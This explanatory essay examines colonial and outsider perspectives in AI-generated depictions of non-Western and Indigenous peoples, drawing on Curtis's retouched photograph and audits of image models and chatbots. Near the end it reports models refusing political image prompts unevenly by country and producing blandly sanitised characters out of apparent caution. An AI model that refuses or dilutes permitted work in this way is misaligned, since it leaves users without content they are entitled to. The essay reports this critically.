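# Colonial Perspectives in AI-Generated Cultural Content Made Without the Communities It Depicts

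## What makes a portrayal of a culture an outsider's or a colonial one?

People now use generative AI to produce stories, school lessons, illustrations and short films about Indigenous and other non-Western communities, often without any member of the community taking part. Critics argue that the results repeat the way colonial officials, travellers and photographers once portrayed the same peoples. Others reply that outsiders have always depicted other cultures, sometimes very well, and that a mistake in a picture does not make it colonial. Part of this disagreement is about terms that are older than generative AI. A photograph from 1910 illustrates them well because historians can compare the version the public saw with the original.

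### The clock in the lodge

The American photographer Edward S. Curtis (1868–1952) spent about three decades on *The North American Indian*, a series of books and prints published between 1907 and 1930. He believed that Native peoples' ways of life were dying out, and he wanted to record them before they disappeared. One plate, "In a Piegan Lodge", shows Little Plume and his son Yellow Kidney sitting on the ground with a pipe between them. Both men were Piegan, a Blackfeet people of Montana. The Library of Congress catalogue entry, reproduced in *In a Piegan lodge* on the photography website Luminous-Lint, dates the print to about 11 March 1910.

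Curtis liked the plate for the objects it showed. The museum label in Stark Cultural Venues' *In a Piegan Lodge* quotes him calling it "full of suggestion of the various Indian activities". He pointed out the pipe and tobacco cutting board, a buffalo-skin shield, a long medicine-bundle, an eagle-wing fan and the deerskin objects hanging from the lodge-poles.

The original image also contained a small, round alarm clock on the floor between the two men. Curtis exposed a glass negative, and a printer then transferred the image by hand to a metal plate, inked the plate and pressed it on paper, a process called photogravure. Ken Gonzales-Day, of Scripps College in California, traces the clock's disappearance to the transfer, which left a blur in the finished print just left of the right-hand man's elbow. Crystal Bridges, a museum of American art in Arkansas, places the change earlier, on the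 negative itself. But the museum also reports that prints from the original negative show the clock, which fits Gonzales-Day's account better.

The clock was one item among many. According to the textbook caption in Macmillan's *Little Plume and Yellow Kidney*, Native people at the time widely used furniture, clothes and consumer goods from outside, including Singer sewing machines. Curtis kept such things out of the frame, and he retouched other photographs to remove belts and watches. Crystal Bridges notes that he also dressed some sitters in garments that people no longer wore or wore only for special rituals. The pictures therefore left out most of the evidence that his sitters were living in the twentieth century.

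Curtis photographed the Piegan for an outside audience. The banker J. P. Morgan financed much of the fieldwork, and Curtis sold the volumes by subscription at prices only rich collectors and large libraries could afford. To promote them, he toured American cities in 1911 with the "Indian Picture Opera", a show of projected photographs with a live orchestra and his own narration.

### Said, Hall and Quijano

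Three writers supply most of the ideas that critics now apply to pictures like this one. The literary critic Edward Said studied how British, French and later American authors described the Arab and Islamic world. In *Orientalism* (1978) he gave his title three connected meanings: the academic study of the Orient, a style of thought that starts from a basic difference between East and West, and the institutions through which the West described, taught about and ruled the region. One of his examples is the French novelist Gustave Flaubert, whose meeting with an Egyptian courtesan, Kuchuk Hanem, gave Europe an influential model of the "Oriental woman". She never described herself, and Flaubert could speak for her because he was foreign, male and comparatively wealthy. Said thought this literature was more than a collection of lies that the truth would dispel. It was durable because universities,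 publishers and governments had invested in it for generations.

In "Cultural Identity and Diaspora" (reprinted in *Theorizing Diaspora*, Braziel and Mannur 2003), Stuart Hall, a Jamaican-born cultural theorist who worked in England, uses "regime of representation" for the dominant set of images and stories through which people see a group. For Hall, every such regime is also a regime of power. Western images classed black people as different and also had the power "to make us see and experience ourselves" as the Other. No single picture can do this, so on Hall's account one missing clock matters far less than a whole national stock of pictures without clocks.

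In *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano (2007) uses "coloniality" to mean patterns of power and knowledge that began under colonial rule and continue after it ended. Colonisers sorted people into ranked races, and the ranking lasted longer than their governments. They also treated European ways of knowing as the universal standard, so other peoples became objects of study and were seldom recognised as people who study. Quijano's concept explains how a portrayal can be colonial even when its maker neither has nor wants a colony.

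### Telling an error from a gaze

Two definitions draw on these ideas.

*Outsider's gaze*: a way of showing a community that reflects what outsiders expect or find striking, rather than how its members see themselves.

*Colonial gaze*: an outsider's gaze that carries the rankings of colonial rule, such as civilised over primitive or modern over timeless.

Every colonial gaze is therefore an outsider's gaze, but many outsiders' gazes are not colonial. A factual error is something else again, and people often run it together with both. Each calls for its own test, and Curtis's plate can serve for all of them. (Finer sortings exist: one scheme for coding AI-written captions has five kinds of harm.)

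A portrayal contains a factual error if the evidence contradicts something it claims, regardless of who made it. A Piegan photographer who put the wrong date on a picture would be in error, and Curtis was not in error when he identified a pipe. Pictures seldom state their claims, so what a viewer may fairly conclude depends on the title, the caption and the kind of work. "In a Piegan Lodge" may be accurate as an inventory of traditional Piegan possessions, but it is false as a record of what was in that lodge when Curtis took the photograph. Curtis offered his series as a record, so it is fair to judge the plate as one and count it as a factual error.

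A portrayal shows an outsider's gaze if it differs from how members of the community portray themselves and the differences follow the expectations of an outside audience. Native photographers were already working in Curtis's day. Benjamin Haldane, a Tsimshian, ran his own studio in Metlakatla, Alaska, and Richard Throssel, who was Cree, worked in Montana. A generation later, the Kiowa photographer Horace Poolaw made a well-known portrait of himself and another Kiowa airman, Gus Palmer, wearing feather headdresses with a B-17 bomber. Poolaw evidently saw no conflict between the headdress and the aeroplane, though Curtis, or his buyers, saw one between the medicine-bundle and the clock. The plate shows an outsider's gaze because the objects Curtis kept are the ones that suggested "Indian activities" to people who were not Indians.

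This verdict is less certain than the verdict on the error. People tidy up for portraits, and Little Plume may have preferred to appear among his finest things and without an alarm clock. If he asked for its removal, the picture is partly his own self-portrayal. A deeper difficulty is that cultural identity, as Hall argued, has no fixed essence to recover. It keeps changing, and it belongs to the future as much as to the past. So "how its members see themselves" has no single answer at any moment, and one member's dislike is not enough to make a portrayal fail. The portrayal must fall outside the range of things that members would recognise, in a direction that suits outsiders.

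One test for a colonial gaze is whether the portrayal would make sense without ranking one people above another. Imagining the same treatment of the maker's own society helps to answer this. Nobody in 1910 thought of removing the clock from a banker's portrait to make him look more authentically American. Removing the clock from Curtis's photograph of a Piegan lodge makes sense only on the belief that a Piegan man with an alarm clock is less Piegan, which reserves modern life for one people and denies it to another. Gonzales-Day similarly writes that the clock implied modernity to Curtis, and Crystal Bridges adds that its removal suggested a tribe untouched by the outside world. Both infer the motive from the result, but the belts, the watches and the outdated clothes all suggest the same motive.

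One can honour a people as noble relics and still deny them a place in the present, so the ranking remains even though Curtis plainly admired the people he photographed and gave decades of his life to the work. A better defence is that he was reconstructing the past. Other photographers of the period, such as Roland Reed, openly aimed to re-create Native life as they thought it had been, and a picture of a lodge in 1850 should not include an alarm clock. A plate titled "A Piegan lodge sixty years ago" would pass the test. But Curtis's title has no date, and his sitters were two living men whose names he knew. The plate therefore does show a colonial gaze, although much of the fault lies in how he presented it, and an honest caption would have corrected a good deal of it.

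Small changes to the plate show that the three faults are distinct. If Curtis had left the clock in and labelled the men as Crow, he would have made only a factual error. If he had kept the clock and the right names, but had asked the men to wear ritual dress because buyers liked it and said so in the caption, he would have misled nobody, but the gaze would still have been an outsider's. If he had kept everything in place and added a remark that such people could have no real use for a clock, the picture would have been colonial even though nothing had been erased from it. So correcting the facts in a portrayal, which is usually the easiest repair, may leave the other two faults in place.

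### Outsiders at home, and outsiders who do it well

Whether someone is an outsider depends on their relation to the community, not on state borders. Curtis was an outsider in Montana even though it was part of his own country. Little Plume's people had lived there before it became part of the United States. Similarly, a Han Chinese studio that shows the Miao, one of China's minorities, only as dancers in festival costume is portraying fellow citizens from an outsider's perspective. Who counts as an outsider also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Hall observed that Martinique and Jamaica look much the same when seen from the rich West, but profoundly different when seen from each other. A Jamaican film-maker in Martinique is an insider for some purposes and an outsider for others.

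Whether a domestic portrayal is also colonial depends on where its ranking of peoples comes from. India clearly inherited such a ranking from British rule. The 1931 census counted "primitive tribes", and independent India created an official category of "Primitive Tribal Groups" in the 1970s, replacing the word "primitive" only in 2006. An Indian advertisement that showed these communities as living fossils would be drawing on a colonial ranking, even if everyone involved was Indian. The Miao case is harder. Chinese empires ranked the peoples on their frontiers long before Europeans arrived in force, and scholars can reasonably disagree about whether "colonial" is the right word for what remains of that ranking, but a portrayal can be an outsider's either way.

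An outsider's portrayal can also be accurate and respectful. Even Said called Edward William Lane's nineteenth-century account of the manners and customs of the Egyptians a classic and praised its "enormously intelligent and brilliant details". In the same introduction, he wrote that a European or American who studies the Orient comes to it as a European or American first and as an individual second. Lane's position gave him access, readers and an assumption of superiority, but he still observed closely and wrote well. Said was studying how consistent Western ideas about the Orient were with one another, and said he had little to contribute on how far they matched the real place. Calling a work Orientalist in his sense therefore does not show that it is wrong. Similarly, historians still use Curtis's photographs, as Macmillan points out in the same caption that describes the retouching.

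Conversely, if Hall is right that a regime of representation can teach people to see themselves as others see them, a community member can portray their own culture with an outsider's gaze, whether for the tourist trade or out of sincere conviction. The tests therefore apply to the portrayal, and the maker's identity is only a reason to apply them more carefully. Whether an outsider should make the portrayal without asking is a separate moral question.

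### The people behind a generated picture

Stark Cultural Venues lists an engraver alongside Curtis, so an engraver may have removed the clock to carry out Curtis's wishes. A picture from a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written requests, involves more people, most of whom never meet.

- The makers of the source material took the photographs and wrote the captions from which the model learned. Curtis is very probably one of them, since his pictures are out of copyright and all over the internet.
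- The model's developer chooses and filters that material, and then adjusts the model until its output looks right to the people who judge it.
- The person prompting decides what to ask for, in which words, and when a result is good enough to keep.
- The editor selects, crops and corrects, and usually writes the caption.
- The publisher, which may be a school, a museum, a company or someone with a video channel, puts the result before an audience and decides whether to mention that a machine made it.

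One person can do several of these jobs. For example, a teacher who types a prompt, picks a picture and prints a worksheet does the last three.

When none of these people belongs to the community, nobody involved knows the culture from the inside, so an error that a member would notice at once gets through unless somebody looks it up. Outsiders also make every choice about what is interesting, and no member is there to tell them to leave the clock in. The absence of members from the process makes all three faults more likely but doesn't prove any of them. The picture may be neither wrong nor colonial, since a careful editor with good reference books may produce something that members would accept.

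To count as one of the people who shape the content, a member of the community needs to be able to change it. Members may well have contributed source material, because a model's training data can include their photographs and writings, often without their knowledge, but this gives them no say over the result. Little Plume was in much the same position, since he sat in the lodge while other people finished the plate. In Curtis's 1914 feature film, *In the Land of the Head Hunters*, Kwakwaka'wakw people of British Columbia played every part, while Curtis wrote the script and directed.

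Somebody decided to remove the clock from Curtis's photograph of a Piegan lodge, and a critic can name him and dispute his reasons. But when a model generates a Piegan lodge without a clock, it's possible that nobody chose to leave it out, perhaps because the person prompting just asked for a lodge, the developer never thought about clocks, and the clocks had already been removed from the photographs the model learned from.

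## What do image generators and chatbots produce when asked about these communities?

A single generated picture of a lodge without a clock proves very little, since the next picture might include one. Image generators and chatbots produce each output partly at random, so researchers repeat a request many times and look for recurring patterns. Some also send a matching request about another people and compare the results. This comparison lets them apply the earlier test for a colonial gaze by counting how often the makers' own society gets the same treatment. Several of the best-known studies lack such a comparison, which makes their results harder to interpret.

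### South Asian viewers in 2023 and 2026

Research of this kind largely began with *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), in which Qadri, Shelby and colleagues at Google Research asked 36 people to judge generated pictures of their own cultures. Fifteen participants knew Pakistan, thirteen India and eight Bangladesh. Seventeen were academics, nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields, and ten took part because of their lived experience of the culture. Each attended two 90-minute focus groups with people from the same country. Between the meetings, participants suggested events, people and art styles, which the researchers worked into 120 prompts. The researchers ran each prompt through two of four image models and showed participants the first two pictures from each.

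The researchers sorted the complaints into three "failure modes". In one, the models failed to show the subject at all. They could imitate Monet and Picasso, but not the Pakistani painters Sadequain and Gulgee. A prompt for Heer Ranjha, a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, produced a lone man who looked to one Pakistani participant like a North Indian monarch.

Other pictures showed a dominant culture instead of the one requested. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. Participants also described a hierarchy within South Asia. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis saw Indian clothes in the pictures of a "South Asian family", and pictures for Bangladeshi Language Day, which honours protesters who died for the right to use Bengali, contained Hindi writing. Dominant groups were also the default in pictures of India. The prompt "Indian cultural dancers" produced upper-caste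 forms such as Bharatanatyam but no folk dances of marginalised castes, and the pictures of Indian houses of worship mostly left out every religion except Hinduism.

The other complaints were about stereotypes. The prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws and none of the city's frescoes or old woodwork. Pictures of Pakistani markets showed old open-air stalls and left out the upscale shopping areas, and one participant felt the pictures were from fifty years ago. Scenes of Dalit life (Dalits are the lowest-ranked people in the caste system) showed dirt and hardship but no music, dance or celebration.

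The old-fashioned markets are the clearest case of a colonial gaze because they show Pakistan as if it belonged to the past, much as Curtis's plate showed the Piegan. The Indian default is harder to classify. A Bangladeshi who finds Hindi on a picture of Language Day is seeing an outsider's view, but the outsider is a larger neighbour. The caste ranking is also much older than British rule. Some participants said that South Asia's own centres of power can portray weaker groups as strangely as the West does.

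Qadri and colleagues say they did not systematically evaluate any model. Four pictures per prompt are too few to show how often a fault occurs. All the participants spoke English and nearly half were academics, so the group probably leaned towards urban and upper-class people. The researchers did not recruit by caste. The models are also long out of date.

A more recent study suggests that the Indian default has persisted. For *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Bangladeshi Hindus aged 25 to 63, in a project that ran from June 2024 to April 2026. One woman asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, and got an answer about the god Rama. A man who asked for pictures of different castes received a Brahmin in a *pagri*, a kind of turban he had never seen a Brahmin wear in Bangladesh. Another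 participant had come across a picture of Rama with very pale skin, although the *Ramayana* describes him as dark. He also complained that generated pictures nearly always show the monkey god Hanuman angry or fighting, when the Hanuman he grew up with was wise and compassionate.

A Western view of Hinduism probably does not explain all of this. The participant who objected to the pale Rama thought the god looked almost European, but Das and colleagues connect the reduced versions of the gods to images that are already popular commercially, politically and online. Chatbots also explained caste to one man as a matter of "qualities and duties", a flattering account, and he pointed out that people in Bangladesh do not experience caste that way.

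The interviews also showed benefits, some of them substantial. A 52-year-old woman who had never studied scripture used AI to find verses that spoke to stress at the office. Caste rules barred a 31-year-old man from touching certain scriptures because he was not a Brahmin, so he asked a chatbot what they contained. He called this a loophole. Even the participant who disliked the pale Rama had seen serene pictures of deities that were closer to how individual devotees imagined them. Such pictures could help people who meditate on a god's form but can't draw.

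These accounts are participants' memories, not test results. Participants often described pictures that other people had made and posted, so the system and the prompt are unknown. The complaints about Rama and Hanuman both come from one 29-year-old man. The study is good evidence that such outputs exist and matter to believers, but weak evidence of how common they are.

### Adding the word "Indigenous"

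Counting how often a feature recurs requires a fixed set of prompts. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested for what they call exoticism, in which a few striking features of a culture appear again and again, often at the expense of accuracy. A feature has to persist when the rest of the prompt changes, so a stereotype in one picture isn't enough.

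One study covered 13 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America, with the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia for comparison. Between March and May 2025, the researchers asked Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image model, for pictures of a person from each country, and then of the same person in situations such as cooking, hiking, working and taking a flight. They also made some pictures with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model at the time.

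They compared the pictures using CLIP, a program that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Cosine similarity then scores how alike two lists are, from 0 to 1. The score is low if the cook wears an apron and the hiker carries poles, since those pictures differ from the plain portrait, and high if the same costume appears in every picture.

The three comparison countries averaged 0.40, with a high of 0.42 for the United Kingdom and Australia. The other thirteen averaged 0.74, with a low of 0.63 for Colombia. Papua New Guinea scored 0.88 because the images showed its people shirtless in face paint whatever they were doing. Other images showed Mexicans hiking and playing football in sombreros, and Egyptians boarding flights in the striped headcloth of the pharaohs.

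The gap is large, and the sombreros are visible without any measurement. But the number measures how similar the pictures are, and a costume can be both repetitive and accurate. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that white robes and turbans are common in Sudan, though not universal. CLIP may also rate pictures from some countries as more alike than a human viewer would. The researchers reply that using CLIP adds no further bias because Stable Diffusion uses it too, but the two could just as well share a bias. The number of pictures is also unclear, since the main text gives 25 per prompt while the appendix describes 480 prompts run twice, or 960 pictures in all.

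The researchers then requested the same activities with the word "Indigenous" added. In the images, Americans and Australians "at work" sat at office desks with paper and computers, while Indigenous Americans and Indigenous Australians handled sticks and twigs in the countryside. Australians socialised in an apartment, and Indigenous Australians did so outdoors on the ground. Americans "in Parliament" (the prompt's wording, though the US legislature is Congress) sat in official chambers, while Indigenous Americans gathered around a fire. In images of people wearing caps, Americans wore baseball caps and Indigenous Americans wore feathered headgear.

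The replacement of a legislature with a campfire meets the test for a colonial gaze better than anything else in the image studies. It depends on the belief that Indigenous people don't have legislatures, when many Native nations have elected councils. Distinctive clothing is easier to defend, because a person who types "Indigenous" presumably wants the word to make a visible difference, and a Navajo accountant at her desk may look like any other accountant. But that doesn't explain the campfire, or why feathers appeared when the prompt explicitly asked for a cap.

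However, the evidence here is thinner than for the 13 countries. Ghosh and colleagues judged these pictures by eye, report no similarity scores for them and print only a selection. They grew up in India and acknowledge that they could not identify what is specific to particular peoples, which is also why they used the broad term "Indigenous". The evidence is similarly thin for their pairs of pictures set in India, in which a Brahmin professor teaches in a classroom and a Dalit professor teaches outdoors to students sitting on the ground.

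ChatGPT showed a similar pattern, though much less often when the setting was a technology store. In *Evaluating Machine Perception of Indigeneity*, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2023) had it complete a sentence about "the indigenous person" in a field, a technology store or a subway, with 30 variants for each place, and did the same for a white person. The Indigenous person was stereotyped in 80% of the sentences set in the field, 93% of those in the subway and 26% of those in the store. In the subway, the Indigenous person wore "bright ceremonial attire" among ordinary commuters, while white people did ordinary things in all three places. Few sentences were openly insulting.

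The store result suggests that costume appears less often when the setting has an obvious activity. But ChatGPT itself described the stereotypes and, alongside human judges, labelled the sentences, although its labels closely matched theirs. Asking for 30 variants at once also pushes a model towards increasingly colourful ideas, and a prompt that mentions little besides ethnicity invites a sentence about ethnicity.

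Native people hardly appear when a prompt does not mention them. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) examined 500,000 language model outputs, and one of its tallies has 109 instances of "Native American", eight of "Navajo", seven of "Cherokee" and none of "Lumbee", "Muscogee", "Tlingit" or "Native Hawaiian". It also found that many of the stories that did include "Native American" followed old plots, some with a "noble savage" who is simple, pure and at one with nature, and some with a kindly white rescuer. In both text and pictures of that period, Native people were usually either missing or stereotyped.

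Larger samples exist for nationalities. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, generated 11,800 stories with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, most of them for a named nationality. They found that the stories contained cultural stereotypes, but also that they resembled one another and emphasized stability over change. This similarity complicates the charge of a colonial gaze, because a timeless village is much weaker evidence that nations are being ranked if it appears in stories about nearly all of them rather than only some.

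### Scenes from the colonial past

Errors matter more in pictures of the past, because they can misstate who held the land and how they lost it. Olli Hellmann, a political scientist at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, asked OpenAI's Sora, a system best known for video, for still pictures of the country between the 1700s and the 1860s. Hellmann (2025) explains in *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* that he kept the prompts vague so that the pictures would show the system's defaults. Repeating a prompt gave nearly identical pictures each time.

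Given the prompt "New Zealand in the 1700s", an image generator produced a steep forested valley in golden light, with a few Māori figures as decoration. The picture had no food gardens and no *pā*, the fortified settlements that Māori built. Hellmann, whose study appeared in the journal *Kōtuitui*, compares it to the Romantic landscapes of nineteenth-century colonial painters such as John Gully, who showed the land as pristine and unclaimed. The prompt "A Māori in the 1860s" produced a sepia studio portrait of a dignified man in a cloak, although Māori communities fought colonial forces over land in that decade. Captain Cook appeared as a calm bringer of civilisation. According to Scimex's *Colonial bias found in AI-generated images of Aotearoa* (Aotearoa is the Māori name for New Zealand), the pictures overall showed Māori life before colonisation as unchanging and colonisation itself as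 peaceful and consensual.

The valley is stronger evidence than the portrait. Photographers in the 1860s posed nearly everyone in studios, so a prompt for an English settler of that decade might well produce the same sepia portrait, and Hellmann's account mentions no such comparison. But a landscape without gardens or fortifications is factually wrong for a country that people had farmed and defended for centuries, and the error favours those who later claimed the land was empty. Hellmann's account covers only one system, however, and does not give the number of pictures. It also includes a generated picture from social media that shows history from a Māori perspective, so these tools can produce something else when people ask for it.

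An earlier experiment with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, supports the same conclusion. Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) shows the result of the prompt "British Empire colonizes Africa": people in colonial uniforms and people in exaggerated "African-style" clothing enjoying each other's company beside an elephant. A prompt about King Leopold II of Belgium colonising the Congo produced a Black Leopold. Such a picture includes more Black people than an accurate one would but hides more of what happened to them, so counting the Black people in a historical picture is a poor way to judge it.

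### Captions for photographs of human zoos

The study that makes the most direct claim about a colonial gaze ran an image generator in reverse. Midjourney has a "describe" function: a user uploads a picture and receives text. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025), in *‘We can see a savage’*, used it on photographs of "human zoos", the shows in which Western organisers exhibited colonised people to crowds, mostly between the 1870s and the 1930s. They tried 134 photographs from the web, of which Midjourney's moderation filters rejected 34. In July 2024 they generated 20 captions for each of the other 100 with version 6 of the system, and coded the resulting 2,000 captions for five kinds of harm. (They generated further captions, 3,839 in all, for close reading.)

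| Harm | Meaning in the study | Example | Share of 2,000 captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | Mislabelling a people, missing the meaning of what they wear or do, or ignoring violence against them | Captions identify Sara Kaba people, from what is now the Central African Republic, as African Americans | 54.5% |
| Essentialism | Reducing a varied culture to a few fixed traits | People from Dahomey, now Benin, become "tribal warriors" | 41.6% |
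| Othering | Presenting people as the exotic, violent or primitive opposite of the West | Kawésqar people, whom kidnappers took from Chile to Paris in 1881, become "cavemen" | 28.4% |
| Infantilization | Treating adults as children, or as carefree and in need of care | Six Congolese people aged 18 to 31 become "children", and the hunter who took them to London their "teacher" | 26.8% |
| Dehumanization | Describing people as animals, hybrids or things | Captions describe people whom organisers forced to jump into a pond in Liège as an "exotic animal show" | 11.1% |

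A caption can contain several harms, and 202 of the 2,000 contained at least three. Some of the harms are more colonial than others. Calling the Sara Kaba African Americans is a factual error that a person can make without ranking anybody, whereas othering, infantilization and dehumanization, as Alenichev and colleagues define them, do rank people. If one accepts the coding, between 28% and 66% of the captions contain at least one of these three, depending on how much they overlap, and even 28% is a lot for a commercial product.

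The captions alone do not show where the ranking came from, because colonisers had already staged the photographs. Organisers picked the costumes, built the huts and told people to dance, so a caption that mentions tribal warriors may simply describe what the organisers wanted visitors to see. Alenichev and colleagues also chose photographs that circulate widely online, to raise the chance that Midjourney had been trained on them. That is a sensible way to look for a colonial gaze, but it selects a bad case, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary pictures of living communities.

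The study reports no comparison set either. Captions for photographs of European villagers from the same decades, or for photographs that Indigenous people took of one another, would have shown how many of these mistakes the system made with everyone. The system was clearly bad at old photographs. It identified the director of the Berlin Zoo as the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, and its captions for exhibited people included "a great cucumber" and "Ethiopian leprechaun". The describe function also seems to write text in the style of Midjourney prompts, including codes for the shape of the picture, so it is not quite a tool for stating facts.

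Alenichev coded the captions alone, though all the co-authors read them and agreed on the scheme, and the article gives no figure for how often a second coder would have made the same judgements. The categories are also broad. The words "traditional" and "native" count towards essentialism, and a caption that mentions people smiling can count as infantilization, so a museum label might be flagged too. The article acknowledges that such judgements are subjective, particularly for infantilization and othering.

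One of the researchers' most striking parallels may come largely from Midjourney reading words printed on the photograph. Its captions for a photograph of people from Cape Lopez, in what is now Gabon, at an exhibition in Buffalo in 1901 closely matched the original text, down to "savages" and "cavemen rite". Seventeen of the photographs had legible captions printed on them, and the researchers think this is the only one where Midjourney's output responded to the printed words.

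The study's best evidence is the stereotypical objects that captions mentioned but the photographs did not show. Captions that called people Hawaiian added coconuts, flower skirts and palm trees. Others added boomerangs for people labelled Aboriginal Australians and pipes for those labelled Native Americans. The organisers' staging can't explain objects that were never there, and random mistakes would not match each people's stereotype so closely. A comparison set would still have helped to show how often this happens and whether captions also add stereotypical objects for other groups, such as a beret and a baguette for a French farmer.

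### Image and video systems in 2026

Midjourney version 6, Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3 are now old. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent audit of AI-generated pictures, *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They wrote 280 prompts for everyday subjects such as "a living room", covering housing, work, politics, religion and ten other areas. They wrote each prompt in English with no place named, and then for 31 combinations of a language and a place, for example asking in Italian for a living room in Italy. They gave the resulting 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026.

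All three systems rewrite a user's request before generating an image. The next section discusses this rewriting as a cause, but the rewritten requests are also outputs, and Urman and colleagues analysed them in three stages.

1. They measured how far the rewritten request for a named place differs in meaning from the rewritten request with no place. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two texts, so 0 means no difference.
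2. They measured what they call flattening, as the average of two shares. One is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. The other is the share of the 280 subjects in which at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words turns up.
3. They read the twenty most distinctive words for each place and judged whether they matched familiar stereotypes.

A high score at the first stage is not a fault in itself, since a living room in Italy should differ from one in Japan. It becomes a problem when the same few words recur across prompts about weddings, offices and buses, a pattern Ghosh and colleagues found in clothing. Results for the United States were closest to those for prompts that named no place. Results for non-Western and non-English-speaking places differed far more, drew on narrow vocabularies across unrelated subjects, and produced recognisable stereotypes.

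The last judgement depends on the researchers' own reading, but their study design is stronger than most. It covers many places, has a built-in baseline, and used prompts written by people from 12 national backgrounds. Because it studies whole countries and regions, it is little help in judging how a system portrays a minority within one.

The audit also found that DALL-E 3 refused 152 prompts and GPT-Image-1.5 refused 105, even after five retries. Both refused political scenes in non-Western or authoritarian countries disproportionately often. Imagen 4 refused no prompts. Refusing avoids a bad picture, but it also means a user may be able to get an image of a protest in one country and not in another.

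*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 overwhelmingly produced white, light-skinned people when prompts mentioned no particular place or people. In 2025, Ghosh and colleagues described a pattern in which some people are invisible unless the user names them and overdressed once the user does. Research from 2026 supports both parts of this pattern, at least at the level of countries and skin colour.

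Results for video, a newer medium, are if anything less encouraging. *CultureScore* (2026) used 2,943 prompts about ten countries to generate 6,174 videos with three models, Veo 3.1 Fast, LTX-2 and Wan 2.2, and checked the people, behaviour and setting separately for cultural faithfulness. The models with the best scores for visual quality had the worst scores for cultural faithfulness, and rankings by native viewers reflected this split. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding suggests that a realistic-looking video is not necessarily faithful to the culture it depicts. *CultureVidBench* (2026) tested seven video models and found substantially worse results for under-represented cultures than for those with plenty of material. Written signs and sound were particularly hard to get right.

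*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) tested four recent image models, including GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, and found more biased content in storyboards and comics than in photographs. Biased content was also more common with Korean prompts than with English ones. The study covers social bias in general, not particular peoples, but the result is relevant to anyone who uses these systems to make illustrated stories, since stories need characters with roles, and those roles can be assigned according to stereotypes.

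Chatbots have become better at recognising bias in tests, but they still write stereotypes. *StereoTales* (2026) notes that leading models have nearly maxed out the standard tests, with Claude Opus scoring 99.7% on one called BBQ. Yet in about 650,000 stories written by 23 leading models in ten languages, it found more than 1,500 overrepresented links between kinds of people and particular traits. The links varied with the language of the prompt.

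Some of the remaining faults may be side effects of caution. In interviews for *Fabula* (2026), a project on writing tools, one writer wanted a sassy older Central Asian woman, like many she had known, but kept getting a bland one, which she attributed to a fear "of offending". A request for a Muslim character produced a generic Muslim name and changed nothing else in the story. This is much milder than the captions of 2024, and most people would rather have a bland character than an insulting one. But a Muslim character with nothing Muslim about her except her name is a mild form of cultural erasure, so a developer who only suppresses stereotypes may replace one of the five harms with another.

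Whether an image seems harmless also depends on the viewer's community. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, where 524 people tried to make image models fail and submitted about 26,000 examples. Some Nigerian participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because they associate cats with witchcraft. An automated audit would probably have passed it. Because participants were looking for failures, the collection can't be used to estimate how often they occur in normal use, but it includes kinds of failure that existing safety categories miss, such as violations of religious norms and disregard for local customs.

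Each of these audits uses its own prompts, so none of them measures how much systems have changed since Qadri's participants saw four pictures per prompt in 2023. The audits also rarely examine how systems depict a particular people. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found that automated audits look mainly at gender, race, skin tone and occupation. They therefore provide little information about, for example, how often a current model adds feathers to a picture of a Navajo accountant.

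## How does an outsider's view get into a generative system?

A stereotype can enter a generated picture at any point between a photographer's camera and the user's choice of the finished image. For example, a user might ask a text-to-image model for "a village festival" among the Mende, one of the largest peoples of Sierra Leone, and get masked dancers in raffia costumes. Mende communities do have masked dances, so the picture may contain no factual error. But village festivals also involve speeches, loud music and a lot of people eating. If every attempt produces masks, the system has reduced the festival to the part that visitors photograph. The evidence on how this happens comes from studies of other requests and is much stronger for some steps than for others.

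### Photographs and captions

Developers build training collections mainly by gathering pictures and any attached text from the web. One source is the photo-sharing site Flickr, which supplied every picture in COCO, a standard collection. For *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) collected 2,000 pictures from each of four African and four European countries, paired by population, and checked where the uploaders said they lived. Foreigners had taken about 2.7 pictures of Sierra Leone for every one taken by a local. Locals had taken most of the pictures of Switzerland, which has about as many people.

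Users report their own location, so a Sierra Leonean who lives in London counts as a foreigner when visiting home. In the researchers' full collection, foreigners outnumbered locals by 329% in Sierra Leone, but they also outnumbered locals by 39% in Switzerland. The study gives less support to the idea that foreigners photograph different things. Paid annotators found nearly the same share of public places (about 90%) and outdoor scenes (just under 80%) in the African and European pictures. But their questions did not cover dress or ceremony, where an outsider's view would be easiest to see.

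Older pictures reach the web when museums and archives digitise them, usually under the institution's own headings. The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York keeps the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania in one department. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces this grouping to the colonial category of "primitive art". The data in *Flickr Africa* start in 2004, so they can't show how much colonial archives contribute.

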